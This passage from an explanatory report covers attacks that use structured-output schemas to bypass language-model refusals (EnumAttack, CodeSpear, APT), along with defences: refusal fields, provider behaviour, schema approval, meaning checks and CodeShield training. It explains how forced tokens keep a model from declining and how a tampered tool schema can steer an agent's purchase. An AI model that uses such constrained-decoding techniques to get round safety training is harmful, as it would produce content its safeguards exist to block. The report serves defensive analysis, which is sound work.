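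The token also has to be available throughout the answer, not only at the start. In EnumAttack the prompt is bland, so there may be nothing to refuse until the schema has forced the harmful request into the text. While the schema is forcing those words, only one ordinary token is valid at each step, and an engine that skips the model's calculation to save time would not detect that the model would have declined. Even if the engine does run the model, the model must be likely to stop after the forced words, which most safety training has not taught it to do.

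Zhang and colleagues also suggest tracking the origin of each token. If the service recorded which tokens the schema forced and which the model chose, an output filter would have better evidence of an attack.

Software that expects valid output now has a weaker guarantee, because every answer is either valid or a refusal, and the developer has to write code for both. Suppose a company sorts 200,000 customer complaints a day into categories, and the model wrongly declines 1 in 2,000. Each day, 100 complaints come back without a category. They are unlikely to be a random sample, since complaints that mention a threat or an injury are more likely to trigger a refusal, and staff may most need to see those. The program should send the uncategorized complaints to a person rather than discard them. If the model refuses partway through an answer, the program may also have to discard an incomplete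 record.

Developers can avoid invalid output by including a refusal option in the schema, for example by allowing the model to return either a category or the word "declined". This protects against accidents, but not against an attacker who writes the schema and leaves that option out.

A service could also let the model respond before applying the constraint. Li, Zhang and Lv restored missing tool calls by running the model once without a schema and again with one. The first pass would also give the model a chance to refuse. This should help against CodeSpear, where the harmful request is in the prompt, provided that the service stops after a refusal. It would help less against EnumAttack, because the first pass would include only the bland prompt. Nobody appears to have tested the method for this purpose, and it would add computation to every request.

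### How providers return refusals

The large commercial services already have ways to report a refusal outside the schema. When OpenAI launched structured output in 2024, it added a separate refusal value so that a program could detect a refusal without interpreting the text. According to OpenAI's current guide, one of its interfaces returns the refusal in its own field, and the other returns it as a separate type of item. The developer's program is supposed to check for a refusal before reading the data.

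Anthropic says that a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response then has the stop reason "refusal", and the customer still pays for the tokens. Anthropic also does not apply the grammar to the model's reasoning before the answer. This probably helps safety, because the refusal-blocking attack APT did much better when it constrained a model's reasoning.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* attributes that stop reason to classifiers that watch the answer as the model writes it, and says that refusals written by the model itself arrive as ordinary text. The company's documentation leaves unclear whether the same division holds under a schema. If it does, a classifier can interrupt a structured answer, but a model that declines on its own may have to do so inside one of the customer's fields. A free-text field has room for a refusal, but a field that accepts only a number does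 not.

In an old thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a user reported that the model had written its apology inside a text field while the separate refusal value stayed empty. When the schema had only a word count field, the model returned zero. This is one person's report about an early version of the feature, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows why developers shouldn't treat an empty refusal field as proof that the model answered the question.

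A block by one of Google's safety filters is different from a refusal by the model. According to Google's *Safety settings*, if a filter blocks the input or the response, the request fails with an error and the blocked content isn't returned. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a separate field that gives the reason a prompt was blocked.

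| Provider | What a program receives | What a careless program might do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A refusal in a separate field or item | Look for data that isn't there |
| Anthropic | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | Save incomplete data as if it were valid |
| Google | An error with no content, when a filter blocks the request | Send the same request again |

Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss its refusals, because they count as successful responses. A refused request in a batch also counts as a success.

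These pages describe how a refusal looks when it happens, not how often a model under a hostile schema will produce one.

### Who may supply a schema

An application that needs only one schema can keep it in its own code and let users supply only prompts. A restaurant's ordering assistant, for example, has no reason to let diners define the format of an order. Diners could still try prompt jailbreaks, but they couldn't use EnumAttack or a code grammar through the application.

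Agents are harder to protect because their tools often come from other companies, and each tool brings its own schema. The agent's owner can read the schema when installing the tool, save a copy, and have the software check the tool's current schema against that copy before every request. In the earlier coffee example, the software could then have held the order until somebody approved the shorter list of suppliers.

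OpenAI's guide suggests a similar check, in which automated rules flag any edit to a schema or to the matching definitions in the developer's code, to keep the two consistent. These rules would also flag tampering, as long as the attacker can't edit the approved copy.

An exact comparison doesn't suit a list that changes every day, such as the suppliers with coffee in stock. The owner could instead approve the database and the program that builds the list from it, and require a person's approval when a regular supplier disappears from the list. This is weaker, because an attacker who controls the database can control what goes on the list.

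Approval also does little to protect a provider when the customer is the attacker, since that customer would approve the malicious schema. The provider could limit how much fixed text a schema may contain, or offer the full feature only to customers it has checked. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for schemas with an unusually high share of fixed text or little connection to the prompt. They describe these checks as lightweight but prone to false alarms. The checks might catch EnumAttack, but probably not CodeSpear.

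### Checking the meaning of a valid answer

A model given a correct schema can still produce a wrong or dangerous order. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens without an attack. The test used 300 invented restaurant orders for a seven-item menu. Some were simple, and others involved allergies, diets, missing items or changes to only one of two dishes. Four open-weight models converted each order into a JSON object twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's structured-output mode, making 2,400 calls in total.

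The table gives the results for structured-output mode. An order counted as correct only if every detail matched. An unsafe acceptance meant accepting an order the restaurant should not have carried out, such as one for a dish containing something the customer was allergic to or an item that wasn't on the menu.

| Model | Valid under the schema | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
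| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In one case, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order in perfectly valid JSON.

The schema did not cause these errors. Unsafe acceptances were slightly more common for every model when the schema was only in the prompt, and for Llama and Gemma the difference was larger than chance would explain. The schema also let each model decline by marking an order as rejected for safety or as needing clarification. The weaker models often ignored these options, so providing a way to refuse doesn't help if the model doesn't recognise when to refuse.

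The percentages won't carry over to a real restaurant, because the menu was tiny, the scoring was strict enough to fail an order for leaving out a default size, and none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. But the gap between valid and correct output is large enough to support Li's advice that the software should check each object against the menu and the safety rules, stop if a check fails, and ask the customer instead of guessing at a correction. It should also record the model's output and the result of the check. Li's benchmark measures the need for these checks, but not how well they work in a deployed system.

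The same approach would help with the tampered coffee order. Before paying, the software could read the price list and confirm that the chosen supplier was the cheapest. The rules for this check have to come from somewhere other than the tool, because the tampered order would pass a check that only tested whether "Alder" was in the tool's own choice list.

These checks suit actions, where the developer can define a correct result in advance, but they are much less useful for catching harmful prose because there is no list of correct answers to compare it with.

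### When the attacker runs the model

An attacker who has the weights can choose the serving software, and most of these defences are outside the weights.

| Defence | A customer attacks a hosted model | A third party tampers with a schema | The attacker runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, such as CodeShield or Circuit Breakers | Helps | Helps only if the model would recognise the result as harmful | Remains until the attacker retrains or guides the model |
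| Reachable refusals | Help if the model has learned to use them | Help only if the model would recognise the result as harmful | The attacker can remove them from the engine |
| Filters | Help | Miss harm that isn't visible in the text | The attacker can leave them out |
| Approved schemas | Help only if the customer doesn't supply the schema | Help | No effect |
| Checks on meaning | Help with actions, not with harmful text | Help | No effect |

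Training is the only one of these defenses that stays with the model when someone downloads it. Zhang, Lu and Li designed CodeShield partly for this situation, assuming that the developer could not control how people decode the model after its release. Their results suggest that CodeShield would stop most attempts by someone who downloads a model, switches on a standard grammar and does nothing else.

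The researchers did not test CodeShield against fine-tuning or against a guide that favours malicious code over harmless code. CodeShield would probably not stop someone willing to fine-tune the model, since there is no evidence that it resists fine-tuning better than other safety training does. An attacker could also combine the model with such a guide, which would act directly on the preference that CodeShield taught.
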